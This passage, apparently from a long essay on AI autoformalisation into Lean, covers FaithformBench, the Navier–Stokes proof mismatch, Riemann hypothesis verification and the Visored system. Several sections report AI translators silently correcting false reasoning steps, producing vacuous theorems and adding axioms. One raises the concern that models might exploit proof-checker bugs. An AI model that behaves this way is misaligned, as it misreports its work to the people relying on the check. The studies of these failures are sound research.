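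In another miss, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The Lean code was consistent and its names were sensible. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, did not catch the error when comparing the code with the question, where "by" means that Max made the design. The sample of 50, with six misses, is too small and selective to give an error rate, but the misses show that the split of 95 faithful and 29 unfaithful translations is approximate.

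Mohammad and Sheikh tested a model judge on the altered statements in their benchmark. The judge caught 63 per cent of them at a threshold where it wrongly rejected 3 per cent of the faithful statements. It caught 74 per cent of swapped quantifiers but only 42 per cent of changed number types, which are among the hardest errors for a reader to spot in the code. On 384 translations that a model had produced, the judge's agreement with human experts was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two experts working separately did not fully agree either, scoring 0.81.

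In their own alternative, a language model reads the English and proposes claims that should follow from it and claims that should not. Lean then tries to establish which of these claims follow from the formal statement. This method caught 90 per cent of the altered statements at the same rate of false alarms. It still relies on a model to read the English correctly, and it can miss a change that affects none of the proposed claims.

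The same paper contains the closest thing to a plain error rate for advanced mathematics. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19 per cent of an autoformaliser's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. They do not name the system, and the section they cite for the figure does not describe the pilot. Elsewhere they mention a pilot of 400 randomly chosen outputs, presumably the same one, in which four kinds of error made up 94 per cent of the cases: swapped quantifiers, missing hypotheses, altered conclusions and changed number types. The 19 per cent figure is close to the 20 per cent in the worked example, but it is weak evidence because readers cannot tell which system was tested or how hard the statements were.

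Comparing each translation with a reference answer written by experts would avoid the need for a judge, but reference answers contain errors too. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a widely used collection of undergraduate mathematics. The audit found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful but not false, a total of 56 per cent. A model that translated those problems correctly would be marked wrong because its answers would not match the references.

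### Error induction and silent correction

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates translations without a judge or reference answers. It focuses on one use of autoformalisation, in which a system checks a model's chain of reasoning by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. Some steps will be false, and a faithful translation of a false step is a false Lean statement.

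Take the step "a > b and b > c, so a > c", about real numbers. It is true, and its Lean version should be provable. Now change the conclusion to "so c > a". The Lean version should be false, and a prover can confirm this by proving the negation, for instance with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0. Translation can go wrong in either direction:

| Step in English | Lean statement is provable | Lean statement is refutable |
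|---|---|---|
| True | As it should be | Error induction |
| False | Silent correction | As it should be |

A translation can turn a true step into a false formal statement, which is called error induction, or a false step into a true one, which is called silent correction. Detecting either requires only knowing whether the English step was true and whether Lean can prove or refute the formal statement. Nobody has to compare the meanings, because if the truth has changed, the meaning must have changed too.

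The benchmark can show that a system is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator would get a perfect score if it turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1, even though it would discard everything the steps were about.

When checking a model's reasoning, silent correction is a worse failure than error induction. Error induction produces a false alarm, in which a correct step fails and somebody spends time rechecking it. Silent correction makes the checker pass a wrong step, so nobody has a reason to recheck it. ChatGPT did this when it repaired the wrongly factored polynomial described earlier.

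Retrying failed translations makes the checker reject fewer true steps but accept more false ones. Suppose each translation attempt silently corrects 20 per cent of false steps and introduces errors into 5 per cent of true ones, and the system tries up to three times until something is provable. If the attempts are independent, only about one in 8,000 true steps will fail all three times, but 49 per cent of false steps will pass. A developer who tested only true steps would think that retrying had improved the checker.

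A silent correction may help someone who wants a theorem rather than a check of their reasoning. If a mathematician types 118 instead of 108, a Lean statement with the right number is probably more useful than one that repeats the error. This becomes a problem when people check reasoning with a translator built to produce theorems, because it may correct the errors they are trying to find.

### How the benchmark produces its false steps

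The steps come from ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 chains of reasoning that language models wrote for problems from school arithmetic up to olympiad level. Human experts had marked the errors, and Cornish and colleagues kept the 1,179 chains that had none. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to divide these chains into steps and record which earlier steps each one relied on. They then discarded steps that only introduce notation, such as "let x = 5", which left 12,784 steps.

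GPT-5.2 then wrote a false version of each step, following instructions to introduce a small, plausible error such as a dropped coefficient or a wrong sign. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a separate model built for proving theorems in Lean, tried twice to prove each translation and twice to prove its negation.

Cornish and colleagues say the method is sound if most of the original steps are true and most of the altered ones are false. Three language models judged 97.8 per cent of the alterations effective. One of them, GPT-5.2, was partly judging its own work, but human annotators checked 219 examples and agreed with it on 96 per cent. Excluding every alteration that a judge had rejected changed no result by more than a percentage point. A weak prover doesn't undermine the method either, because it leaves more cases undecided and the benchmark doesn't count those as failures. The true failure rates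 can therefore only be higher than the measured ones.

I think the context is a more serious worry than the alterations.

Each system received a step with only the earlier steps it relied on, and the prompt for dividing up the chains told GPT-5.2 to leave out the problem statement. If a condition appeared only in the problem, a faithful translation of the remaining text could be false, and the benchmark would record an induced error. In one such case, a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, and the step is a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Herald, one of the systems tested, kept only the condition abc = 1, and the prover refuted its statement with the values 1, −1 and −1. Such cases are probably uncommon, since Cornish and colleagues inspected 210 steps by hand and found no missing link that made a step invalid. VeryTrace, discussed in a later section, deals with this difficulty by keeping the context separate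 from the reasoning.

### Which systems corrected the errors

Cornish and colleagues tested eight systems. Four were small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, trained specifically to write Lean: Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun. The others were general-purpose models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

All four specialised systems often corrected false steps silently. Goedel was the best at translating true steps, with the fewest induced errors overall. On the three harder problem sets, it was the only one to produce unusable Lean for less than 10 per cent of inputs, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training these systems to produce correct, provable Lean code.

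The way the rate is calculated explains part of this pattern. The benchmark divides silent corrections by all the false steps, including those for which a system produced nothing usable and so could not have corrected anything. Herald failed to produce usable output most often, so it had fewer chances than Goedel to silently correct a step. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the general-purpose models also produced usable Lean most of the time, yet all of them had lower rates of silent correction than the specialised systems. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall and beat Goedel on every problem set.

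The reason they did better is less clear. They are far larger than the specialised systems and have no special training for this task. Their prompt also included an instruction not to correct mistakes and an example of a false sum translated exactly as written. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and a developer would want to know which one matters, since changing a prompt takes much less work than changing a model.

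The general-purpose models still made such errors, and the published examples show how varied they are:

| System | False step | What the Lean statement said |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 |
| GPT-5.2 | The segment is 12 units long (the right length is 13) | 12 = 12 |
| Kimina | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right value is 45) | The same, but with x a natural number |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same, but with division of natural numbers |
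| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, with itself as a hypothesis |

Only StepFun corrected anything in the ordinary sense. GPT-5.2 left out the geometry. Kimina's theorem is vacuous because no natural number satisfies its condition, and in Qwen Plus's version both sides round down to 0. Claude's case is debatable, because the sentence is close to a definition and leaves little to prove unless "change" already has a meaning. The paper calls this behaviour sycophancy, but the benchmark measures only the outcome, and several of these cases look more like carelessness than a wish to please.

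Cornish and colleagues also combine the failures into one score, where lower is better. It adds half the rate of error induction, half the rate of silent correction and the full rate of unusable output. Goedel has the best score of the specialised systems despite its silent corrections. The score can mislead anyone choosing a checker. In an invented example, a system with rates of 2, 40 and 5 per cent, in that order, scores 26, and one with rates of 10, 20 and 20 per cent scores 35. The first system has the better score but lets through twice as many false steps.

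To see whether the results depended on the kind of errors GPT-5.2 makes, the team repeated the test of the specialised systems with errors made by fixed rules, such as changing the last number or swapping an operator. The ranking stayed the same. Goedel's share of provable false steps rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets, perhaps because cruder errors are easier to repair. The rules also sometimes leave a step true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", which would also raise the share.

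### Newer models

These rates should not be applied to the stronger models released since the experiments. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its tendency to add axioms when stuck may matter less in a model that gets stuck less often. The errors planted in FaithformBench are also simpler than those a strong model is likely to make in its own reasoning, so a low rate of silent correction on the benchmark would not guarantee a low rate in practice.

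More capable models do not clearly translate more faithfully. Among the specialised systems, the most capable translator made the most silent corrections, while the much larger general-purpose models made fewer. A stronger model is better at following an instruction to copy an error exactly, but also better at noticing the error and finding a statement that avoids it. Better provers add to the uncertainty because they can prove some mistranslated statements that a weaker prover would have left undecided. Anyone planning to use a new model as a checker can easily repeat the test by giving it false steps from the intended subject, with the same prompt and number of retries as in actual use.

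## The Navier–Stokes proof: a checked theorem and a written argument that differ

A model that repairs or replaces an argument while translating it into Lean can mislead anyone who takes the Lean file as a check of the written proof. In the most prominent case so far, OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem on 8 September 2026. The theorem is proved, but in October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs use different arguments in places, so the Lean proof does not confirm every step of the written one.

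### What OpenAI released

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and an outside force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0.

The first equation applies Newton's second law to each small parcel of fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, for instance by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blow-up.

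The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. Under statements A and B, any flow that starts smooth and has no outside force stays smooth forever, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under statements C and D, which cover the same two settings, there is no smooth solution that lasts for all time for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force.

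OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the argument 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

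The exact claim, given in the README of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* collection of Lean files, is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. Besides a flow that blows up, the proof needs a lemma that the solution is unique, because otherwise another flow with the same initial data and force might stay smooth. One of the disputed steps is in that lemma.

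Statement C allows an outside force and statement A does not, so both could be true. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts care about the version without a force. Three other mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that version. "The Clay problem is settled," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, "but the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not." A formal statement can therefore match the official wording exactly and still not express the question that people had in mind.

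### Where the two arguments differ

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish translating an entire text faithfully from the easier task of using a written proof as a guide to find a Lean proof of a theorem that is already stated correctly in Lean.

A system that does the easier job drafts a Lean proof, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the draft with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, Lean can accept only a proof that departs from it.

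One difference that Bastounis and colleagues found concerns Lemma 8.6 of the written proof, which solves the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known periodic function of two variables, φ is the unknown, and N is a derivative in a fixed slanted direction. The proof splits F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and divides each wave's coefficient by a number that depends on k. Some of these divisors are small, so the division can enlarge a coefficient by a factor of about |k|.

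The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ. Its written proof uses m + 4 bounded derivatives of F, which make the coefficients of F shrink like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. The division removes one power of |k| from this decay and taking m derivatives removes m more, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of 1/|k|³ over all nonzero k is finite, so the bound holds. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5 derivatives of F to give the same kind of bound. Its proof ends with 1/|k|⁴, whose sum is also finite.

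This count of powers supports the written bound, so the mismatch doesn't suggest an error in the prose. But the Lean theorem doesn't prove the bound with m + 4.

The other detailed example is in the uniqueness lemma. The proof takes two solutions, calls the difference between their velocities w, and aims to show that w is zero. Along the way it bounds an effect of the pressure in a region of size R. Let B measure the size of w there and A the size of its gradient. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

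| Version | Upper bound | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | (B + 1)√B / R + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4) | At almost every moment |
| Lean proof | (√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4) | At every moment |

The last terms are the same, but the Lean bound also depends on A. Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to a difference in method. The written proof cites a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses a version of that theorem that is much easier to prove, but it involves an extra derivative, which brings in A. A likely reason for this choice is that a Lean proof cannot simply cite published results. The model has to prove whatever the library lacks, so using easier facts can save work.

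Bastounis and colleagues used a version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that had produced the Lean proof, to look for such differences. They pointed it to two passages that worried them, and each time it described a mismatch in a little over three minutes. Checking its answers by hand took much longer. Two passages picked because they looked doubtful cannot be used to estimate how much of the proof differs. Bastounis and colleagues also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but their examination of it is only preliminary.

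### What the mismatch puts in doubt

The differences don't affect the theorem. Lean accepted a complete proof of it, so the bounds in that proof were good enough. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the theorem is correct but make no claim about whether the written proof is. Hales, writing the same month, lists the result among the major formalised theorems, alongside the four-colour theorem.

Some coverage blurred this distinction. Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, an article on a Greek technology site, reported that the discrepancies call the validity of OpenAI's proof into question. That concern can only apply to the written proof. The discrepancies remove a reason to trust it, but they don't show that it contains a mistake.

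A search in December 2026 found no public reply from OpenAI. In its README, OpenAI describes the Lean files as formalisations of the "results" in the papers. That description could be accurate even if the arguments in the Lean files differ from those in the papers.

The written argument matters to anyone who wants to reuse part of it. A mathematician who needs the bound with m + 4 derivatives for another problem has to check it by hand, and AI-written papers do contain errors. According to Xena, OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers in its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

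Many mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman argues that a Lean certificate is a poor substitute for testing an argument oneself, because mathematicians develop their intuition through that testing.

### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is difficult in principle, "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with an author who picks a polynomial p from a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

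The algebra is trivial, but there may be no such n. For the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no n fits the definition and r does not exist. Lean can accept a translation anyway, because its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the theorem reduces to 4 = 4. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation and say that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

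To refuse in the right cases, the translator has to determine whether n exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Later work showed that a polynomial equation can encode a program, so that the equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Determining whether some n leaves the equation without a solution therefore means determining whether the program runs for ever on some input.

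Even a device that solved the halting problem would not be enough to decide whether a program stops on every input. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and if the program ran for ever on one of them, the search would find it. But if the program stopped on every input, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device always works. Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty. This is the basis for their comparison with "any computational problem".

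The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every possible definition. It still allows one that is right whenever it answers but sometimes reports that it can't decide. The theorem also doesn't show how often hard cases occur in ordinary texts. The simpler polynomial took one line to settle, and a careful textbook proves that a number exists before using it. Human translators can't settle every case either, unless people can solve problems that no program can.

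A translator can also avoid the decision by adding an explicit hypothesis to the Lean theorem that n is the smallest number of the required kind. Anyone applying the theorem to a particular polynomial would then have to prove that such a number exists. This may not be faithful, since the author asserted that n exists and the translation only assumes it. But a reader can at least see the assumption, whereas Lean's default value hides it.

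Most of the mistranslations in the previous section do not involve undecidable definitions. A better translator could avoid swapping quantifiers or changing number types, and no theorem rules this out. The example's more practical warning is that when a system keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it, a default value can lead Lean to accept the translation while the gap remains.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a long proof of a short statement

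Nobody can read the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in full. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 separate modules. The statement, however, is short. In Mathlib it amounts to:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reviewer can check each condition separately. Without the exclusion of −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is 0 at those points. The point 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean's version has to return one. `1 / 2` is an exact half because `s.re` is a real number.

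The reviewer also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a result that depends on closely related functions. The successful proof is evidence that the definitions are right, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

The remaining danger was that the proof had replaced a definition somewhere in its 17 million lines and so established a theorem about something else. To check for this, the Lean and Mathlib communities compared the proved theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib. Sutherland confirmed that 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. The communities ran the proof checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the source could not interfere.

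Breitner wrote one of those checkers in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Some people feared that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem, but Breitner has not seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to.

The release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but the statements here were less familiar. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, while the release supplies its own three statements about L-functions. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0. Allowing equality would have made those two statements false and so unprovable, but a condition that excluded too many zeros could have gone unnoticed.

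### Statements that are harder to review

A formal statement about fluids needs definitions of a smooth solution, its energy and how long it lasts. An earlier attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem, unrelated to OpenAI's, shows how such a statement can go wrong. In March 2025 Kim Morrison pointed out on the Lean community's forum that its final statement was that, for a particular given problem, a smooth solution either exists or breaks down. For a single starting flow, this is close to saying that there is a solution or there isn't, which can be proved without knowing anything about fluids.

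In January 2026 somebody claimed a proof based on the same collection of statements. Tomas Skrivan looked at the Navier–Stokes statement and thought it was wrong. One objection was that the statement made a solution's time T a real number, which has to be finite, whereas the Clay problem is about all time. Experts spotted problems on both occasions, but someone else still relied on the collection ten months after Morrison's warning.

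Reviewing is harder still when a model translates whole books. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote responses from the forum. One user examined a book for which Meta reported 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that the proved parts of the algebraic geometry material were exactly those already in Mathlib. Both users commented on individual books rather than auditing all 26. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems, which in these books was no substitute for human review.

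If a definition in a shared library is wrong, later theorems that use it may still have valid proofs, but they will be about the wrong thing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, and warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

Software is likely to make the problem more common. Writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). As models take over that work, people will spend more of their remaining effort writing and reviewing specifications.

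Even a simple specification can leave something out. If a sorting program is only required to produce output in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The specification must also require that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Programmers know this example well, but a payroll system may have hundreds of rules, some unwritten, and no established theory to test its definitions against.

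Reviewers can still test such a specification by removing one condition at a time and looking for a bad program that would now pass, as *The Twenty Lines* does with the conditions in the Riemann statements. If removing a condition makes no difference, either the condition is redundant or the reviewer has misunderstood what it does.

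## Visored: controlled English turned into Lean

Some proof systems take their input in a controlled natural language, because formal statements are easier to review when they read like ordinary mathematics. *Integration of controlled natural language in formal mathematics systems* (Cerna, De Lon and colleagues, 2025) defines a controlled natural language as a restricted part of a language such as English, with a fully formal grammar and meaning. Zhai and colleagues designed Visored, a prototype from June 2026, so that language models could write in one. The model writes a proof in restricted mathematical English. A fixed program then turns the sentences into a typed intermediate representation and checks them, and another program can generate Lean from the result.

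Visored uses controlled English because language models have seen far more English than formal code. Formal libraries cover a small fraction of mathematics, and the rest exists only in textbooks, papers and lecture notes. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean could also read and correct a text in controlled English.

### Mizar and Naproche

The idea goes back to the 1970s, when Andrzej Trybulec started the Mizar project. Mizar's formal language imitates many features of mathematical English but is not a subset of it. *The Isabelle/Naproche Natural Language Proof Assistant* (De Lon, Koepke and colleagues, 2021) describes Naproche, which accepts real English sentences such as "Let n be a natural number". Naproche translates them into first-order logic, in which "for every" and "there is" apply to objects but not to properties of objects. Automatic provers then fill the gaps between the steps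 of the proof.

A related system, GFLean, translates single statements into Lean and leaves placeholders for the proofs. Cerna and colleagues report that it handled 42 of 62 undergraduate-level statements after minor rewording. The other 20 failed mainly because the grammar did not cover their wording. This kind of failure is fairly safe for a checker, because a fixed grammar rejects a sentence it doesn't cover, whereas a language model may produce a translation that is plausible but wrong. But whoever rewords a statement can change its meaning.

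Restricted English can also force a change in the argument. *Autoformalizations in Naproche with Large Language Models* (Wirtz, 2026) rewrites part of a set of lecture notes for Naproche, including a proof that n + 0 = n. The notes use ordinary induction, which goes from each number to the next. That principle is about every property of numbers at once, so first-order logic can't state it directly. Wirtz instead uses Naproche's built-in strong induction, which assumes the claim for all smaller numbers. Visored requires induction to start at 0, so a claim about every n ≥ 1 has to be restated as a claim about m + 1. These changes don't affect the theorem, but the program checks a slightly different argument from the one in the source.

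### Two cubes

One of the examples in the Visored paper comes from a 2008 American school competition. With different letters, the text is:

```text
Let t ∈ ℝ.
Let s ∈ ℝ.
Assume t > 0.
Assume s > 0.
Assume t³ = 1.
Assume 6s² = 2(6t²).
The goal is to prove s³ = 2√2.
Then t = 1.
Then s² = 2.
Then s = √2.
Then s³ = 2√2.
```

The letters t and s stand for the side lengths of two cubes. The first cube has volume 1, and the second has twice its surface area. The goal is to show that the second has volume 2√2. The text doesn't mention cubes because the problem reached Visored as equations.

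The parser handles words and formulas separately. The words must match a template from a list. In these templates, "Then", "Thus", "Hence" and "Therefore" all introduce a claim to prove. The list is stored in ordinary files, so a user can add a template without changing the parser. If a sentence fits no template, or a formula contains an unknown command, Visored rejects the text and marks where the problem is.

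The next stage gives each part of a formula a type, working from the inside out. Each expression gets the smallest number system it naturally belongs to. In 6s², the 6 is a natural number and s is a real number, so the product is real. A table determines the result's type for each combination of types. When a name could mean two things, Visored reports an error instead of choosing.

This stage records what the prose leaves unsaid. A model that writes Lean directly has to fill in these details itself, and also decide matters such as which library theorem to cite and what happens in edge cases. Zhai and colleagues describe recovering the unsaid information from ordinary mathematical text as the hard part of autoformalisation, because many typed expressions look the same on the page. They want the language model to judge what the author probably meant.

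Each "Then" is a gap that Visored's solver has to close:

- 1 is the only real number whose cube is 1, so t = 1.
- Putting t = 1 into the surface equation gives 6s² = 12, so s² = 2.
- Since s is positive, it is √2 and not −√2. The symbol √2 also needs 2 ≥ 0, which the solver has to establish.
- Multiplying s² = 2 by s = √2 gives s³ = 2√2.

The solver searches for such arguments using a library of rules, such as the rule that the square of a nonzero number is positive. It works backwards from the claim and forwards from each new fact. Every use of a rule adds to a total, and the solver gives up on the step when the total reaches a set limit.

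If the model had left out "Assume s > 0", the third "Then" would no longer follow, and Visored would report that sentence as the one it could not prove. Lean's error messages also give a position, so Zhai and colleagues are a little unfair to contrast this with a single verdict on a whole Lean file. But Visored's message refers to a step of the written argument, which somebody who knows no Lean can understand. The message doesn't show how close the solver came, so it may be unclear to the model whether the step was false or only too large for the solver to prove.

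If the solver closes every gap, Visored accepts the proof. If the user also wants Lean, a separate stage rewrites the recorded steps in a representation that isn't specific to any output language. This representation lists each operation with its types and the facts it depends on. A formatter then writes each step as a Lean lemma. A formatter for Rocq or Isabelle could start from the same representation, but nobody has written one. Zhai and colleagues expect that writing one would take about as much work as writing the Lean formatter. Visored also has no formatter for runnable code.

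The Lean proofs printed beside the paper's worked examples are hand-written. For a sample of real output, the paper uses the claim that 3! · (2³ + √9)/2 = 33, which takes one line of controlled English and becomes 318 Lean lemmas. The statement of one of them amounts to:

```lean
((9 : ℕ) : ℤ) + -((0 : ℕ) : ℤ) = ((9 : ℕ) : ℤ)
```

This means that 9 + (−0) = 9, where 9 and 0 are natural numbers treated as integers. It is apparently a step towards showing that 9 ≥ 0, which √9 requires. The proof of this lemma alone cites nine facts about how the natural numbers fit into the integers.

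### Checking that an expression is defined

Lean gives every division a value, even division by zero, but Visored accepts 1/x only where the solver can derive x ≠ 0 from what the text has already established. It also requires x ≥ 0 for √x and x > 0 for log x.

Another of the paper's examples assumes that x ≠ 0 and claims that

(4/x)⁻¹ · (3x³/x)² · (1/(2x))⁻³ = 18x⁸.

Visored has to show that every part of the left side has a value before it checks the equation. Dividing by x and by 2x requires both to be nonzero, and the negative powers require 4/x and 1/(2x) to be nonzero. These conditions all follow from x ≠ 0. Without that assumption, Visored would reject the formula and report the part that might be undefined.

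Lean would accept the formula without the assumption "x ≠ 0", because its conventions make both sides 0 at x = 0. A model that dropped the assumption while translating could still prove the Lean theorem, and nothing in the proof would show that a condition was missing.

This check depends on the order of the text. Visored accepts "x ≠ 0 and 1/x > 0" because it can use the first half when checking the second. It would reject "1/x > 0 and x ≠ 0" unless something earlier had ruled out zero. The rule is natural because people read in the same order.

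Some systems before Visored already worked this way. PVS, a proof assistant from the early 1990s, generates similar conditions when it checks types. Naproche runs what De Lon and colleagues call ontological checks. For a formula such as a² + b² = c², it first confirms that a, b and c can be squared and that the squares can be added. By default, Naproche gives an automatic prover one second for each of these checks and three seconds for an ordinary proof step, because the checks should be easier.

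Types help with subtraction too. In one problem, m is a two-digit number and x is a natural number. Dividing 6x by m leaves remainder 1, dividing x − 36 by m leaves remainder 0, and the goal is to show that m = 43. The claim becomes false if it is copied word for word into Lean's natural numbers. For example, x = 2 and m = 11 meet both conditions, because 12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11 and Lean evaluates 2 − 36 as 0. Visored treats the difference of two natural numbers as an integer, so it gets −34, which is not a multiple of 11. The hand-written Lean version avoids the problem by making m and x integers, which makes the theorem slightly more general because x may now be negative.

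Similarly, Visored treats a quotient such as n/5 as an exact fraction even if n is a natural number, which avoids the rounding in the earlier theorem about averages. If a later step needs n/5 to be a whole number, the text has to include that claim, and the solver has to derive it, for instance from the fact that 5 divides n.

A failed check shows the model that a condition is missing, but not whether the source contained it. The model might have left out "x ≠ 0", or the author might have forgotten it. Adding "Assume x ≠ 0" makes Visored's check pass either way. This restores the source's meaning if the model left the condition out, but if the author forgot it, the addition corrects the mistake without flagging it. The new assumption is at least a separate sentence in plain English, so a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing it.

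### The experiment on competition problems

Zhai and colleagues tested Visored on half of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems with formal statements. Anthropic's Claude received each problem in controlled English, including all the assumptions and the goal, and had to add the proof. It wrote some steps, ran Visored, read the error message and tried again. In the end Visored accepted proofs of 222 of the 244 problems, or 91 per cent:

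| Type of problem | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 8 | 8 |
| Algebra | 86 | 88 |
| Number theory | 66 | 68 |
| American school competitions (AMC) | 42 | 45 |
| American invitational exam (AIME) | 13 | 15 |
| International olympiad (IMO) | 7 | 20 |

Zhai and colleagues call their result a coverage study, meaning that the 91 per cent shows how much mathematics the language and rules can express rather than the success rate on new problems. They report that when Claude needed a step that a mathematician would find routine but Visored could not prove, they added a rule for it where they could and then continued, so the same problems served for development and evaluation. They also report that Claude had no fixed limit on its attempts.

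They blame most of the 22 failures on missing features. The rule library lacked the general inequality between arithmetic and geometric means and the fact that the tangent is the sine divided by the cosine. Two problems needed arithmetic modulo n as a number system in its own right, which Visored did not have. One olympiad problem that had passed earlier stopped passing after later changes. Claude may have been partly responsible for at least one failure, since it also found no proof of that problem, according to the list of unsolved problems.

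The experiment doesn't show that controlled English makes proving easier, because nobody asked Claude to solve the same problems in Lean under the same conditions. Specialised Lean provers already solve almost all of miniF2F. The worked examples don't show this either. For the cubes, four short sentences replace more than a dozen lines of Lean. But for the claim that (1/2 + 1/3)(1/2 − 1/3) = 5/36, the Visored text states the goal and four steps, while the Lean proof is a single command.

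The language is easy to read, but a writer has to learn it, so Claude also needed a manual, which the paper reprints. Some of its rules concern differences that are barely visible, or invisible, on the printed page. To square x + 3, the model must put an extra pair of braces around the brackets in the LaTeX source, although the printed formula looks the same. In the description of a set, a plain comma binds more tightly than the "divides" sign, while a comma followed by a thin space binds less tightly, and using the wrong one can crash the program.

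The experiment also leaves out the step where a model could misread the problem. Suppose a model started from the words about the two cubes and doubled the wrong surface area, writing 2(6s²) = 6t². Then s² would be 1/2, and the volume would be √2/4 instead of 2√2. Visored could accept a proof of this answer too. Claude could not make this mistake in the experiment because it received the equations and the answer. The experiment also used controlled English converted from miniF2F's formal statements, and the paper reports no check of that conversion.

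### A verdict without Lean

All 222 successes are proofs that Visored's own solver accepted, and the Lean output is optional. Visored produced non-trivial Lean files for only 32 of the 244 problems. Zhai and colleagues report the files' lengths but not how many Lean accepted.

This matters because Visored's verdict depends on much more code than a kernel's does. The types, rules and formula simplification all have to be right. A false rule could let the solver accept a false step, and the team added rules during the experiment to get past obstacles. Compiling the generated Lean would expose such a rule, because Lean requires a proof of every step.

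Visored relies on this later check by design for one type of solver rule, whose results it leaves for a program on the Lean side to verify. If nobody generates the Lean file, those results are never verified. Comparing Visored's verdicts with Lean's on all 222 proofs would have been a useful check on the solver.

### The cost of generating Lean

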